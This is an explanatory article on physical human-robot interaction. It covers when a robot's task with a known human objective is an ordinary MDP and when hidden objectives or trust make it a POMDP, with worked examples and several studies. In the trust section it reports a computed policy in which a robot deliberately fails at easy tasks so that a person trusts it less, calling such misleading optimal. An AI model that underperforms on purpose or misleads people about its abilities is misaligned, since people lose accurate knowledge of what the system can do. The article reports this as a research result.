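# Known and hidden objectives in physical human-robot interaction: when the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and when it is not

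## A robot arm, a person and a push: the background

In physical human-robot interaction, a person pushes, pulls, twists or guides a robot while it works. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with a household example. A robot arm is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, but carries it too high. The person sees that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they take hold of the arm and push it down. The arm moves with the push, bringing the mug closer to the table, and the person lets go.

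Under the usual control methods, the robot then goes back up to the height it had planned, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug is on the table. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to stay low for the rest of the trip. They reasoned that the person pushed on purpose, because the robot was doing something wrong, and that the push therefore carries information about how the person wants the task done. Such a push is called a correction here, because the person moves the arm for a moment in order to change how the robot does the task.

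Going back to the plan makes sense if the person bumped into the robot by accident, or if the plan was right all along. So the right response to a push depends on whether the robot's program already holds the correct values for the person's wishes and plans with them.

### Notation

The state x lists the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. For an arm with seven joints, like the one in the 2017 experiments, that makes fourteen numbers. The robot acts by applying motor torques (twisting forces) at its joints, written u_r. The person acts too. Their hand touches the arm in one place, but the links work as levers and turn that one force into torques at the joints, written u_h. The arm then moves according to

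ẋ = f(x, u_r + u_h)

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and f stands for the mechanics of the arm. The two torques enter only as a sum, so a twist from a motor and an equal twist from a hand have the same effect on the motion. A push thus affects the arm whatever the software makes of it. Whether the push also alters the robot's plan is a separate matter, and one for the designer.

Features and their weights describe what the person cares about. Features, written φ, are measurable aspects of the task. For a robot carrying a cup, they might include the length of the path, the height above the table, the tilt of the cup and its distance from the person's body. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer journal version of the 2017 work. The objective parameters, written θ, are the weights, one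 for each feature. The reward, which the robot tries to maximise, has a task part given by φ and θ and a further term that penalises the person's effort.

Suppose one person owns a fragile mug and another just wants the coffee soon. The first puts a large weight on keeping close to the table, and the second puts a large weight on a short path. The arm, the table and the features are the same for both, but the best path differs because their weights θ differ.

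Both versions of the work assume that somebody has already given the robot the right list of features. Only the weights are in question.

### Decision problems, with and without a hidden part

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard way to model decisions made step by step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by its states, its actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for taking each action in each state. The robot always knows the current state, though it may be uncertain what an action will do. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so remembering how the arm reached its current state doesn't help predict the next one.

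In the mug example, the joint sensors measure the state, the motor torques are the actions, and f gives the next state. In this model f is deterministic, the special case where one next state has probability one. An MDP also needs a known reward, and the reward here depends on θ.

Solving an MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Unlike a planned path, which lists where the arm should be at each moment, a policy also covers places where the arm was never meant to be. If someone shoves the mug twenty centimetres down, the policy already contains an action for that position. That action need not be to move back up, because the best policy takes a different route from the new position if the reward favours it.

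Actions can be compared by their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, gives an example in which a character called Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is sick, partying brings an immediate reward of 2 and relaxing brings 0, but Sam has a 50% chance of recovering if he relaxes and only 10% if he parties. When later weekends are counted, each weighted at 0.8 times the one before, the Q-value is 23.81 for relaxing and 22.0 for partying, so Sam should relax. The robot arm faces the same kind of trade-off. A torque that sends the mug straight across the room may bring a high immediate reward but have a poor Q-value if it leaves the mug high in the air for the next few seconds.

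All of this assumes that the agent can see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the agent gets observations that give it some information about that part. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot should keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and update it after every action and observation. Its policy then maps each belief to an action.

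Their example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If there is no square in that direction, it stays put. When it does not see the goal after the first attempt, its belief shifts from a third on each of the three squares to 0.10 on the first, 0.45 on the second and 0.45 on the fourth. After a second attempt, again with no goal in sight, the probability that it is in the fourth square is 0.74, so it has a fairly good idea of its location without ever having observed it directly.

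The arm with the mug can measure its own joint positions but not θ, so Losey and colleagues treat θ as a hidden part of the state and the person's pushes as observations of it. The robot's belief, b(θ), is a probability distribution over what the person might want. In one of their simulations, θ was 1 if the person wanted the mug near the table and 0 if not, and the robot initially assigned a probability of 0.1 to θ = 1. A downward push should raise that probability by an amount that depends on the observation model, which is the assumed probability of each human action given the situation and θ.

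### How controllers have treated a push

Robot engineers had good ways to handle a push long before anyone modeled it as a POMDP, but most of them addressed a different problem, that of keeping the person safe.

The crudest response to a push is to treat it as a disturbance and keep driving the arm along its path. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, used this as the baseline in tests on a 14-kilogram arm with a torque sensor in every joint. They compared it with several reactions that the robot triggers when it detects contact. The robot can stop, retreat from the force, or go limp, with the motors supporting only the arm's own weight so that a person can move it freely.

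Haddadin and colleagues also added a subtler scheme, in which the arm stays on its planned path but a push against the direction of travel slows it, then halts it, then drives it backwards along the same path. If the person steps aside, the arm carries on. Above a set force, the controller switches to one of the other reactions, such as going limp. They meant the threshold to separate wanted contact from accidents, so the older work did not treat every push as a collision. But only the part of a push that opposes the motion counts, and the mug travels more or less level, so a gentle downward push would hardly change anything. The person can make the arm wait or back up, but cannot make it take a lower route.

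Impedance control is the most common method, and it suits the mug better. In 1985 Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued that controlling position alone or force alone is inadequate once a robot does mechanical work on its surroundings. A controller should also set the relation between the two, meaning how much force the arm returns when something moves it off course. The approach is still in use (*A Unified Fractal Impedance Control Framework* (2026) cites the 1985 paper). In the form that Losey and colleagues give, the arm behaves according to

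M_r(q̈ − q̈_r) + B_r(q̇ − q̇_r) + K_r(q − q_r) = u_h

Here q is the actual position of the joints and q_r is their planned position. One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. Every term on the left measures a departure from the plan.

The K_r term acts as a spring, pulling the arm back harder the further it is from its planned position. A small K_r makes the arm feel soft. The B_r term acts as a damper, resisting any difference between actual and planned speed, which keeps the arm from bouncing around the path. M_r sets how heavy the arm feels when someone tries to accelerate it away from the plan. The person's push is on the right side of the equation.

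If the person holds the mug steadily ten centimetres below its path, the departure is constant, so the terms in M_r and B_r vanish and the push has to balance only the spring. With an illustrative stiffness of 200 newtons per metre at the hand, that takes 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. When the person lets go, the right-hand side drops to zero and the spring brings the arm back to its path. To keep the mug low for the whole trip, the person must therefore keep pushing with 20 newtons. Bajcsy and colleagues show the same pattern in force recordings, where people interacting with an arm of this kind have to go on pushing.

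For their experiments they used a simpler version that sets the motor torque directly:

u_r = B_r(q̇_r − q̇) + K_r(q_r − q)

The differences have changed sign because this torque pulls the arm towards the plan. In *Interaction Control*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Hogan writes the same spring and damper for the position and velocity of the robot's hand.

Neither equation contains θ. The objective affected only the planner's earlier choice of the path q_r, and the push cannot change that choice. Hogan built his framework on this division between planning and control. A high-level supervisor plans the movement and sends commands to a low-level controller, but does not use sensor data to adjust those commands during the movement. This is reasonable for drilling or grinding, where the forces come from a workpiece rather than a person with preferences about the task. In the mug example, it means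 that the person can keep pushing the arm without changing its planned path.

The other responses also leave the plan unchanged. An arm that rejects the push never leaves its plan, and an arm that stops or goes limp later resumes the task as planned. Losey and colleagues explain this in terms of objectives, noting that the planned path was the best one for some θ, so a robot that returns to it is still acting on that θ.

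One borderline case is a 2016 controller by Li and others, which Losey and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work. It learns weights from a person's pushes, but these weights set how much tracking error, human effort and robot effort matter. The controller learns how firmly to hold the arm to its path, making the arm less stiff when the person pushes harder, but it doesn't change the path.

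Industry has moved more slowly than the laboratories. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues reported in *Safe Robot Reflexes* (2024) that a rapid stop was the only standardised reaction to a collision, and that more elaborate reactions had not reached commercial use. Their framework considerably widens the choice of reactions, but in its last phase the robot still ends the reaction and returns to its nominal task. That is the desired outcome after an unforeseen collision, which is the case they were writing about.

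### The claim about a known objective

Bajcsy and colleagues' central claim about θ, made almost in passing, is that the problem would simply be an MDP if the robot knew θ. The MDP would have states x, actions u_r and the reward already described, and the person "would never need to intervene". Since the robot does not know θ, the problem is a POMDP. The journal version repeats the reduction to an MDP but replaces the remark about never needing to intervene with the milder statement that the robot would understand what it means to complete the task optimally.

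The journal version adds that only the person knows θ, and that different users have different objectives, which can change from one task to the next and even from day to day.

The claim has a mathematical half, that knowing θ turns the problem into an MDP, and an empirical half, that in practice nobody can give the robot the right θ beforehand. Both versions spend at most a few sentences on each half before moving on to the learning method. Their experiments with people don't test the empirical half. The researchers needed to know the true objective to measure how well the robot performed, so they chose it themselves in advance and showed participants the path to aim for.

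## Solving the task when the objective is known

Suppose the robot's program already holds the person's true θ. To see why the problem is then an MDP, start with the reward, which Bajcsy and colleagues write as

r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

The robot collects this reward at every timestep.

To get the task part, θ·φ, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Take two features, closeness to the table and directness of the route, and suppose that a low path scores 0.9 and 0.5 on them while a high path scores 0.2 and 0.9. For the owner of a fragile mug, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the low path is worth 0.82 per step and the high path 0.34. Someone in a hurry, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, gets 0.54 from the low path and 0.83 from the high one. (These numbers are made up. A weight can also be negative, if the person wants less of something.)

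The other part is the person's effort. ‖u_h‖² is the sum of the squared joint torques from the person's push, and λ is a positive constant that sets how much this effort matters. Because the torques are squared, pushing twice as hard makes the penalty four times as large. Losey and colleagues note that effort could equally be another feature with its own weight, but they list it separately to stress that the robot should not count on a person to move it.

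The formula doesn't penalize the robot's own torque unless a designer includes such a penalty among the features. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling θ and λ together doubles every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Knowing the objective therefore means knowing how the aspects of the task trade off against each other and against the person's effort.

### Building the MDP

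The states are x and the actions are u_r, as before. Time runs in short steps of length Δt. In one step the arm moves to approximately

x′ = x + Δt · f(x, u_r + u_h)

and the transition rule gives this next state probability one. The reward is the formula above with the person's θ filled in.

The last piece is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Sam's weekends, each worth 0.8 times the one before, had γ = 0.8. Carrying a mug takes a few seconds and then ends, so γ can be 1. Losey and colleagues in effect use this value when they add up the reward along a whole path. When a task has an end, the best action may depend on how much time remains. The robot has a clock, so the time remaining can count as part of x.

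An MDP has a single decision-maker, though, and here two parties apply torque. The model needs some rule for u_h. The simplest is to set it to zero and let the robot plan as if it were alone, which gives

V(x) = max over u_r of [ r(x, u_r, 0; θ) + γ V(x′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. V(x), the value of state x, is the most reward the arm can still collect starting from x. The expression in brackets is the Q-value of the torque u_r, and the best torque is the one with the highest Q-value. V appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give V directly, but it reduces a long problem to a chain of one-step choices. If the values of all states one step later are known, each choice only requires comparing Q-values.

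Instead of setting the push to zero, one can model the person's input. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) does this for robots that help while a person steers an arm with a joystick. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants, but the paper first formulates the problem with that goal known, as here. The result is again an MDP, whose transitions depend on both the joystick input and the robot's action. A model of the person supplies the probability of each input. The robot observes the input before it acts, so the Q-value takes the input as an extra argument.

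Javdani and colleagues list three ways to fill in the person's future inputs: draw them at random from a model of the person, use the most likely one, or assume that the person stops and the robot finishes alone. They used the third in their experiments. It is easy to compute and needs no model of the person, so errors in such a model can't affect it. The problem stays an MDP under any of these rules, because each rule depends only on the state and the goal, and the robot knows both.

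### Why nothing is hidden

In the POMDP version, the robot holds a belief b(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule after each push:

b′(θ) = P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) b(θ) / Σ P(u_h | x, u_r; θ̃) b(θ̃)

where the sum runs over every value θ̃ that the person's objective might have (an integral, if θ is continuous). Now put all of the probability on one value, θ*. Every term in the sum vanishes except the one for θ*, and that term is identical to the numerator. The ratio is 1 and the new belief is the old belief.

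The observation model has cancelled out, so the belief stays at θ* however likely or unlikely a push is from someone with that objective. (A push with probability zero would give 0/0, but the model that Losey and colleagues use gives every push some probability.) A push therefore provides no information about θ. It could still provide information about something else, such as an obstacle that the sensors missed, but an MDP rules this out because x by definition contains everything relevant.

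The robot's optimal action therefore depends only on the state x. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a more general setting, assistance games, in which a human and a robot share one reward whose parameters θ only the human knows. It proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for each player, that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. If that belief never changes, these policies also depend only on the state.

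They also prove that once the robot is working alone and can't learn anything more, it should solve the ordinary MDP for the average θ under its belief. In their example, a robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A robot that considers every θ between 0 and 1/3 equally likely acts exactly like one that knows θ is 1/6. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 at that θ, while the mixed batch is worth 50. If the robot's belief puts all its weight on a single θ, the average is that θ, and the problem is the same as when the objective is known.

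### Why the person need never push

None of this shows that the person can keep their hands off the arm, which requires more than a known θ. The joystick problem, for example, is an MDP when the goal is known, but the person in the model keeps moving the joystick because Javdani and colleagues assume that people act without considering what the robot will do. The cost function in their experiments also does not penalise the person's effort, so it does not favour keeping the joystick still.

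If the arm with the mug can do the task by applying torques u_r, with the person applying torques u_h at some point, it can also do the task by applying u_r + u_h at every moment, with the person applying nothing.

The arm moves identically in both cases because f depends only on the sum of the torques. If the features depend only on the motion, θ·φ is identical too. The effort term is −λ‖u_h‖² at each step in the first case and zero in the second, so the total reward is higher in the second case by the sum of λ‖u_h‖² over all steps (discounted if γ is below 1). Any plan that includes a push is therefore worse than some plan without one, and the optimal plan includes no pushes. A robot that knows θ can compute this plan itself.

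In the earlier example, a person had to push down with 20 newtons to hold the mug ten centimetres below its path. That push only cancelled the upward pull of the controller's spring, so the combined force from the person and the motors was just enough to support the arm's weight. The robot can now produce the same total force alone by no longer pulling up, so its motors exert less force than before and do not have to push down.

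The replacement needs motors strong enough to supply u_r + u_h at every moment. Roboticists call a machine underactuated when it can't accelerate in every direction at will, as a car can't slide sideways into a parking space. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists motor torque limits among the causes.

These torque limits matter even with ordinary loads. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) tested motion planners on 2,600 problems in cluttered scenes for a Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. Planners that ignored torque found a collision-free path in at least about 99% of the problems, but with a three-kilogram load at the hand, the motors could have carried out those paths in only 72 to 77%. A planner that took the limits into account from the start succeeded in 99.7%. Limited torque therefore rarely made the task impossible, but it ruled out many motions, and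 one of those might be the motion the person likes best.

Even when the robot knows the objective, the best plan can include help from the person. When the arm can't hold a heavy box at full stretch, it is optimal for the person to support the box if the gain in task reward exceeds the effort penalty λ‖u_h‖². The person pushes to add strength, and the robot could have worked out in advance that they should.

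The argument also needs features that don't depend on who caused the motion, such as height above the table and tilt of the cup. Use of motor power does depend on this, and cuRoboV2's objective has a term of that kind, which penalises the product of joint speed and motor torque. Suppose for simplicity that the reward includes a penalty c‖u_r‖² and that the chosen motion needs a total torque u. The total penalty is lowest when the person provides a share c/(c + λ) of the torque and the motors provide the rest. If λ is nine times c, the person should do a tenth of the pushing. A designer who wants the person's effort to be exactly zero has to leave the motors' effort out of the reward. A rehabilitation robot would violate the requirement more drastically, since its purpose is to have the patient do the work.

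When all of this holds, the person does not need to push, but may still do so for reasons of their own.

### The mug in three steps

We can solve a small version of the mug problem by hand. The mug starts high and the trip lasts three steps. At each step the arm chooses to carry the mug low or high. A low step gives a reward of θ and a high step gives zero. Changing height in either direction reduces the reward by 0.5. Rewards are not discounted, and nobody pushes the arm. The reward formula has one feature for being low, with weight θ, and one for changing height, with weight −0.5.

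Backward induction solves the task by starting at the last step and working back to the first. Let θ = +1, so the person wants the mug low.

With one step left and the mug high, keeping it high earns 0. Lowering it earns 1 for the low step minus 0.5 for the change, which is 0.5. So the arm should lower it, and the value of being high with one step left is 0.5. If the mug is already low, keeping it low earns 1.

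With two steps left and the mug high, staying high earns 0 now and leaves the arm high with one step to go, which is worth 0.5, for a total of 0.5. Lowering earns 0.5 now and leaves the arm low with one step to go, which is worth 1, for a total of 1.5. We don't need to work out the last step again, because its values already account for everything that can happen later. Repeating the same arithmetic once more gives the values at the start of the trip.

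| Steps left, mug high, θ = +1 | Q-value of staying high | Q-value of lowering | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The arm lowers the mug at once and keeps it low, for a total reward of 2.5. Waiting one step would give 1.5, because each step of delay loses one step's reward and the penalty for changing height applies either way. If the person pushed the mug down at the start, with an effort penalty of 0.2, the motion would be the same and the total would be 2.3.

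Now let θ = −1, so the person wants the mug high. Lowering it would reduce the reward by 1 for the low step and 0.5 for the change, and raising it again, if any steps remained, would subtract another 0.5. Staying high incurs no penalty, so the arm stays high throughout and receives a total reward of 0.

For values of θ in between, whether the arm should lower the mug depends on the time left. With n steps to go, lowering the mug and keeping it low yields nθ − 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if θ is greater than 0.5/n. At θ = 0.3, the arm would lower the mug with two or three steps left, but not with one. These calculations assume the robot knows θ; the same three-step task is much harder when it has to guess θ.

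### What a push does

In this model, a person's push moves the arm to a new state, and the policy continues from there. The effort of the push has already been spent, so it doesn't affect the choice of the next action. That choice would be the same if a gust of air had moved the arm to the same state.

In the three-step problem with θ = −1, suppose someone pushes the mug down when two steps remain. Leaving it low for both steps would incur a total penalty of 2, raising it after one step would incur 1.5, and raising it at once incurs 0.5, so the arm goes straight back up. This looks just like impedance control, which would return the arm to a planned path, but here the arm goes up because high is better by the person's own standard.

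When the person's preference is weaker, whether the arm raises the mug again after a push can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose θ = −0.3, so that the person mildly prefers the mug high, and the push comes with one step left. Raising the mug would incur a penalty of 0.5 and leaving it low a penalty of only 0.3, so the arm leaves it low. With two steps left the penalties are 0.5 and 0.6, so the arm raises it again. Someone who saw only the late push might well conclude that the robot had accepted a correction, but its θ is still −0.3 and it will carry the next mug high. Whether an arm returns after a push is therefore poor evidence of whether it has learned anything, and what it does on the next trip is a better test.

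### Solving it on a real arm

Backward induction requires a value for every state. The mug example had only two heights, but the arm's state has fourteen numbers. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each number would have a hundred trillion states, so nobody computes a value for every state of a real arm.

Some objectives are simple enough to have a formula for V. Javdani and colleagues used a cost that is constant for each step far from the target and shrinks in proportion to the distance once the hand is close. The total cost of reaching the target then follows from the distance, and their robot could choose its action 50 times a second from wherever the arm was. When there were several ways to grasp an object (16 for a ball), the value of the goal was the value of the lowest-cost grasp. This works well for reaching something through free space, but objectives such as keeping a cup upright,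 or low over a table, for a whole trip generally have no such formula.

The usual alternative is trajectory optimisation. Instead of asking what to do in every state, the robot looks for one good path from start to goal. Write ξ for a path, meaning a list of states from the first timestep to the last, and Φ(ξ) for the total of each feature along it. If the features depend only on the state, Losey and colleagues' planner has to find

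ξ_r = the path ξ that maximises θ·Φ(ξ)

In a current example from Sundaralingam and colleagues, the objective penalises acceleration, joint speed and energy, each with a fixed weight. These weights are a θ that programmers chose beforehand. Other requirements are hard constraints rather than features: the arm must not hit itself or anything else, must end at rest close to the target, and must stay within its joint and torque limits throughout.

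The planner describes each joint's path as a smooth curve shaped by a modest number of control points. Starting from a rough guess, it computes where each link of the arm would be along the path and what torques the motion would need, then adds up the penalties. It computes how the total would change if each control point moved slightly, shifts the points in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. On a graphics processor, the whole calculation took 42 milliseconds, of which the torque limits accounted for only 7.

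Motion planning has since become much faster. Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2-Fast*, report an average planning time of 4.4 milliseconds with a three-kilogram load, almost fifteen times faster than the earlier planner. Their planner first finds a path and then adjusts the arm's speed along each part of it. With the objective specified, planning took only 1% of the roughly six-second cycle in which a real arm picked up an object and dropped it elsewhere.

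The best motion depends on the mechanics, f, as well as on θ. In one of their simulations, the arm moved a load between two fixed places. When the load increased from 100 to 800 grams, the planner shifted much of the movement from the second joint to the fifth, because the second would have exceeded its torque limit. The mechanics had changed while the objective stayed the same. In an MDP, both the mechanics and the reward are known.

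A path found this way may not be the best one. Small improvements lead to a path that no small change can improve, but a different route, such as one around the other side of a lamp, may still be better. Planners reduce this risk by starting from several guesses, but Sundaralingam and colleagues state that theirs doesn't guarantee a global optimum. This leaves a gap in the argument about pushing, which depends on the robot finding the best plan. Even if the arm has exactly the right θ, a person could reasonably push it because its planner missed a better route. Such a push would still give the robot no new information about θ, though it might improve the path.

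Once the robot has a path, Losey and colleagues use the spring-and-damper torque to make the arm follow it. This torque is defined for every state of the arm, so it is a policy. But it generally isn't optimal for the MDP, because after a large push it pulls the arm back to the old path even when a different route from the new position would earn more reward.

The remedy is to replan from the arm's current position. Doing this repeatedly, and executing only the first part of each plan, is called model predictive control, and planners that run in milliseconds make it practical. In effect, the robot computes its policy on demand for the states it visits. Losey and colleagues considered planning from the current position but chose to have their robot always replan the full path from start to goal. An arm that replans from wherever the person has pushed it never resists, so the person can't feel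 where the robot meant to go or tell whether it needs another correction. That is a good reason to replan the full path when the robot is learning from the pushes, but a robot that already knows θ needs no correction, and planning from the current position comes closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.

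## Checking what else the reduction assumes

Even when θ is known, the same motor torque in the same state can lead to different next states and rewards, because both also depend on the person's torque u_h, which the robot does not choose. The reduction that Losey and colleagues describe therefore requires a model of how the person behaves as well as a known θ.

### A person who does nothing

Setting u_h to zero suits a task that the arm can do alone, but it can be a wrong prediction of what people do even when the robot has the right objective.

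Take the last step of the mug task, with the mug high and θ = +1. Lowering the mug was worth 0.5 and leaving it high was worth 0. Now suppose the person wants the mug low but is nervous about a descending arm, and with probability q holds it up as soon as it starts to move. The mug then stays high, which earns nothing, and the person's effort subtracts 0.2. Lowering is now worth

0.5(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.5 − 0.7q

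so the arm should try it only if q is below about 0.71. The robot knows exactly what the person wants and still can't choose the best action without knowing q.

### A person with fixed habits

If the robot knows q, it still has an MDP. More generally, suppose it knows the person's policy π_H(u_h | x, u_r), meaning the probability of each push given the state and the motor torque. It can then average over the pushes:

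P(x′ | x, u_r) = Σ π_H(u_h | x, u_r) P(x′ | x, u_r, u_h)

R(x, u_r) = Σ π_H(u_h | x, u_r) r(x, u_r, u_h; θ)

Both sums run over all possible pushes (they become integrals if the torques are continuous). The left-hand sides no longer contain u_h, so they define an ordinary MDP. The arm's mechanics are deterministic, but the averaged transitions are random because the probability of reaching x′ is the combined probability of the pushes that would take the arm there. For planning purposes, the person is now part of the environment. The calculation with the nervous person averaged over two possible pushes in the same way.

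The averaging requires π_H to depend only on x and u_r. It also requires π_H to stay the same when the robot changes its policy, but people often respond to how a robot behaves.

### A person whose trust changes

The nervous person may well relax after watching the arm for a while. In that case q depends on trust, which the joint sensors don't measure. The robot has to infer it, because people start out with different amounts of trust and react differently to the same events. The problem is then a POMDP, even though the robot knows θ. A push is again evidence about something hidden, now the person's trust instead of the task. If trust followed from past events by a known rule, the robot could add the history to the state and keep an MDP, though a much larger one.

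If q is 0.1 for a trusting person and 0.9 for a distrustful one, lowering the mug is worth 0.43 with a trusting person and −0.13 with a distrustful one. If the robot believes with probability b that the person trusts it, lowering the mug is worth −0.13 + 0.56b, which is positive when b is above about 0.23.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) built a POMDP of this kind for clearing a table of three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. When the robot moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. The team scored 1 point for each bottle the robot cleared, 2 for the can, 3 for the glass and 0 when the person intervened. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass. The researchers told participants these scores beforehand, so the person and the robot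 both knew the reward. Only the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was hidden. The researchers used responses from 222 people to estimate how trust changed.

They then compared two robots, neither of which dropped anything. One used a model of the person that left out trust, and it went for the glass first because the glass was worth the most. The other used the trust model, started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass with the second robot. In an experiment with a real arm and 20 participants, nobody intervened on the can with the second robot, and interventions on the glass were 71% lower. Team scores were significantly higher with the second robot in both experiments.

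The order of the objects clearly mattered, but the evidence that trust was the reason is weaker. The model with trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than the one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the similar ratings to early successes counting for more.

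They also computed the best policy for a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. The robot first tries the can to see whether the person intervenes. If they don't, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that they will trust it less and take the glass themselves. In simulation, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. Misleading a person about its abilities can therefore be optimal for a robot with a known objective.

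A newer study, *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), makes it easy to compare fixed habits with hidden trust. People supervised a simulated robot collecting objects from shelves. The human-robot team got 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, −4 if it failed, 0 if the supervisor interrupted and 1 if the robot asked for help. On cluttered shelves, the robot succeeded 75% of the time when left alone.

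Across everyone in the first experiment, supervisors interrupted about 18% of the robot's attempts on cluttered shelves. An attempt was therefore worth 1.02 points on average, just above the 1 point for asking, so a robot that treats the person as having fixed habits never asks. But in the fitted model, a supervisor had a 94% chance of letting the robot proceed when trust was high and a 43% chance when it was low. An attempt is therefore worth about 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one, so the robot should ask unless it is at least about 73% sure that the supervisor trusts it. Solving the full POMDP gave the same threshold, so future rewards hardly affected it. In a second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with the one that never asked.

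Mangalindan and colleagues computed their policy by turning the POMDP into an MDP whose states include the robot's belief about trust. Any POMDP can be rewritten this way, but the resulting MDP differs from the one Losey and colleagues describe, in which x alone is enough to choose u_r.

Trust is only one example of a hidden human state. Chen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Nikolaidis and others on mutual adaptation, in which a person may give up their preferred way of doing a task and follow the robot's. People vary in how readily they do this, and the robot can learn how adaptable or skilled a person is only by watching what they do.

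### Person and robot planned as one

Another approach is to choose the person's actions along with the robot's. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use it for the part of an assistance game in which the robot also knows the goal. The game then becomes an MDP with a single player, a "hive mind" that picks both actions. In the notation for the arm,

V(x) = max over u_r and u_h of [ r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) + γ V(x′) ]

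The maximisation supplies a rule for u_h, so no separate one is needed. For the mug, it normally sets u_h to zero, and the robot can carry out the plan alone. But in jobs that need both the robot and the person, the person has to carry out their half of the plan without being told what it is.

Suppose a person and a robot arm are carrying a heavy box past a pillar. They get 10 if both choose the same side, whether left or right, and 0 if they choose different sides. The joint MDP gives the situation a value of 10. If each picks a side at random, they match half the time and the expected value is 5. Both know the objective, the mechanics and the state, but neither can tell which of the two best plans the other is following.

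*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) studies such problems in a general model where several agents share one utility function. Agents can coordinate by a convention imposed in advance, such as always passing on the left, or learn one. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier argued that the value of a situation is hard to determine until the agents have learned a convention, and proposed adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the problem.

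To see why this helps, suppose the robot can also take the box alone by a slower route, worth 7. In the joint MDP, carrying it together is always best, since 10 is more than 7. But suppose the pair choose sides at random until they first match, then use that side from then on. If they haven't matched with one trip left, the robot should go alone, because 7 is more than 5. With two trips left, it should still go alone, because two solo trips are worth 14, while trying together now is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 7 = 13.5. With three left, they should try together, because that is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 14 = 22, while going alone first is worth 7 + 14 = 21. The best action depends on whether they have already matched, which the robot can't tell from the position of the box.

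The difficulty disappears if one side moves first and the other can respond in time. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game, the robot sees the person's action before choosing its own, so it can follow them to the left or the right. On a real arm, both torques act at once. A robot that updates its motion many times a second may still sense the box being pulled to one side and follow, but only if its controller lets it yield.

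### Evidence from a shared kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which players cook together, and researchers have used a simplified version to test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners. The players share one score and see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives these features as the reason for using the game, since they mean that any difficulty in coordinating must come from the partner's behaviour.

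*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, then put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In Coordination Ring, one of the five kitchens, the cooks move around a ring-shaped corridor and get in each other's way if they go in opposite directions.

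One of their agents planned the best joint actions for both cooks, carried out its own first action, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. This is close to solving the joint-action MDP. Other agents trained by playing with copies of themselves or with a small population of agents. Still others trained with a model that imitated human players, and the researchers treated the model's choices as "part of the dynamics", as in the averaging formula. They recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen, then trained one human model on half of the games to be the agents' practice partner and another on the other half to stand in for a new person.

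The joint planner did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with the stand-in, often because it expected optimal movement and the stand-in was slower. A planner that averaged over a fixed human policy scored much higher when given the stand-in's exact policy. When given the practice model instead, a somewhat inaccurate model of the stand-in, it got stuck in loops and scored very little. The loops arose partly because the planners and the human models always chose their most likely action. The planners ran in only two of the kitchens.

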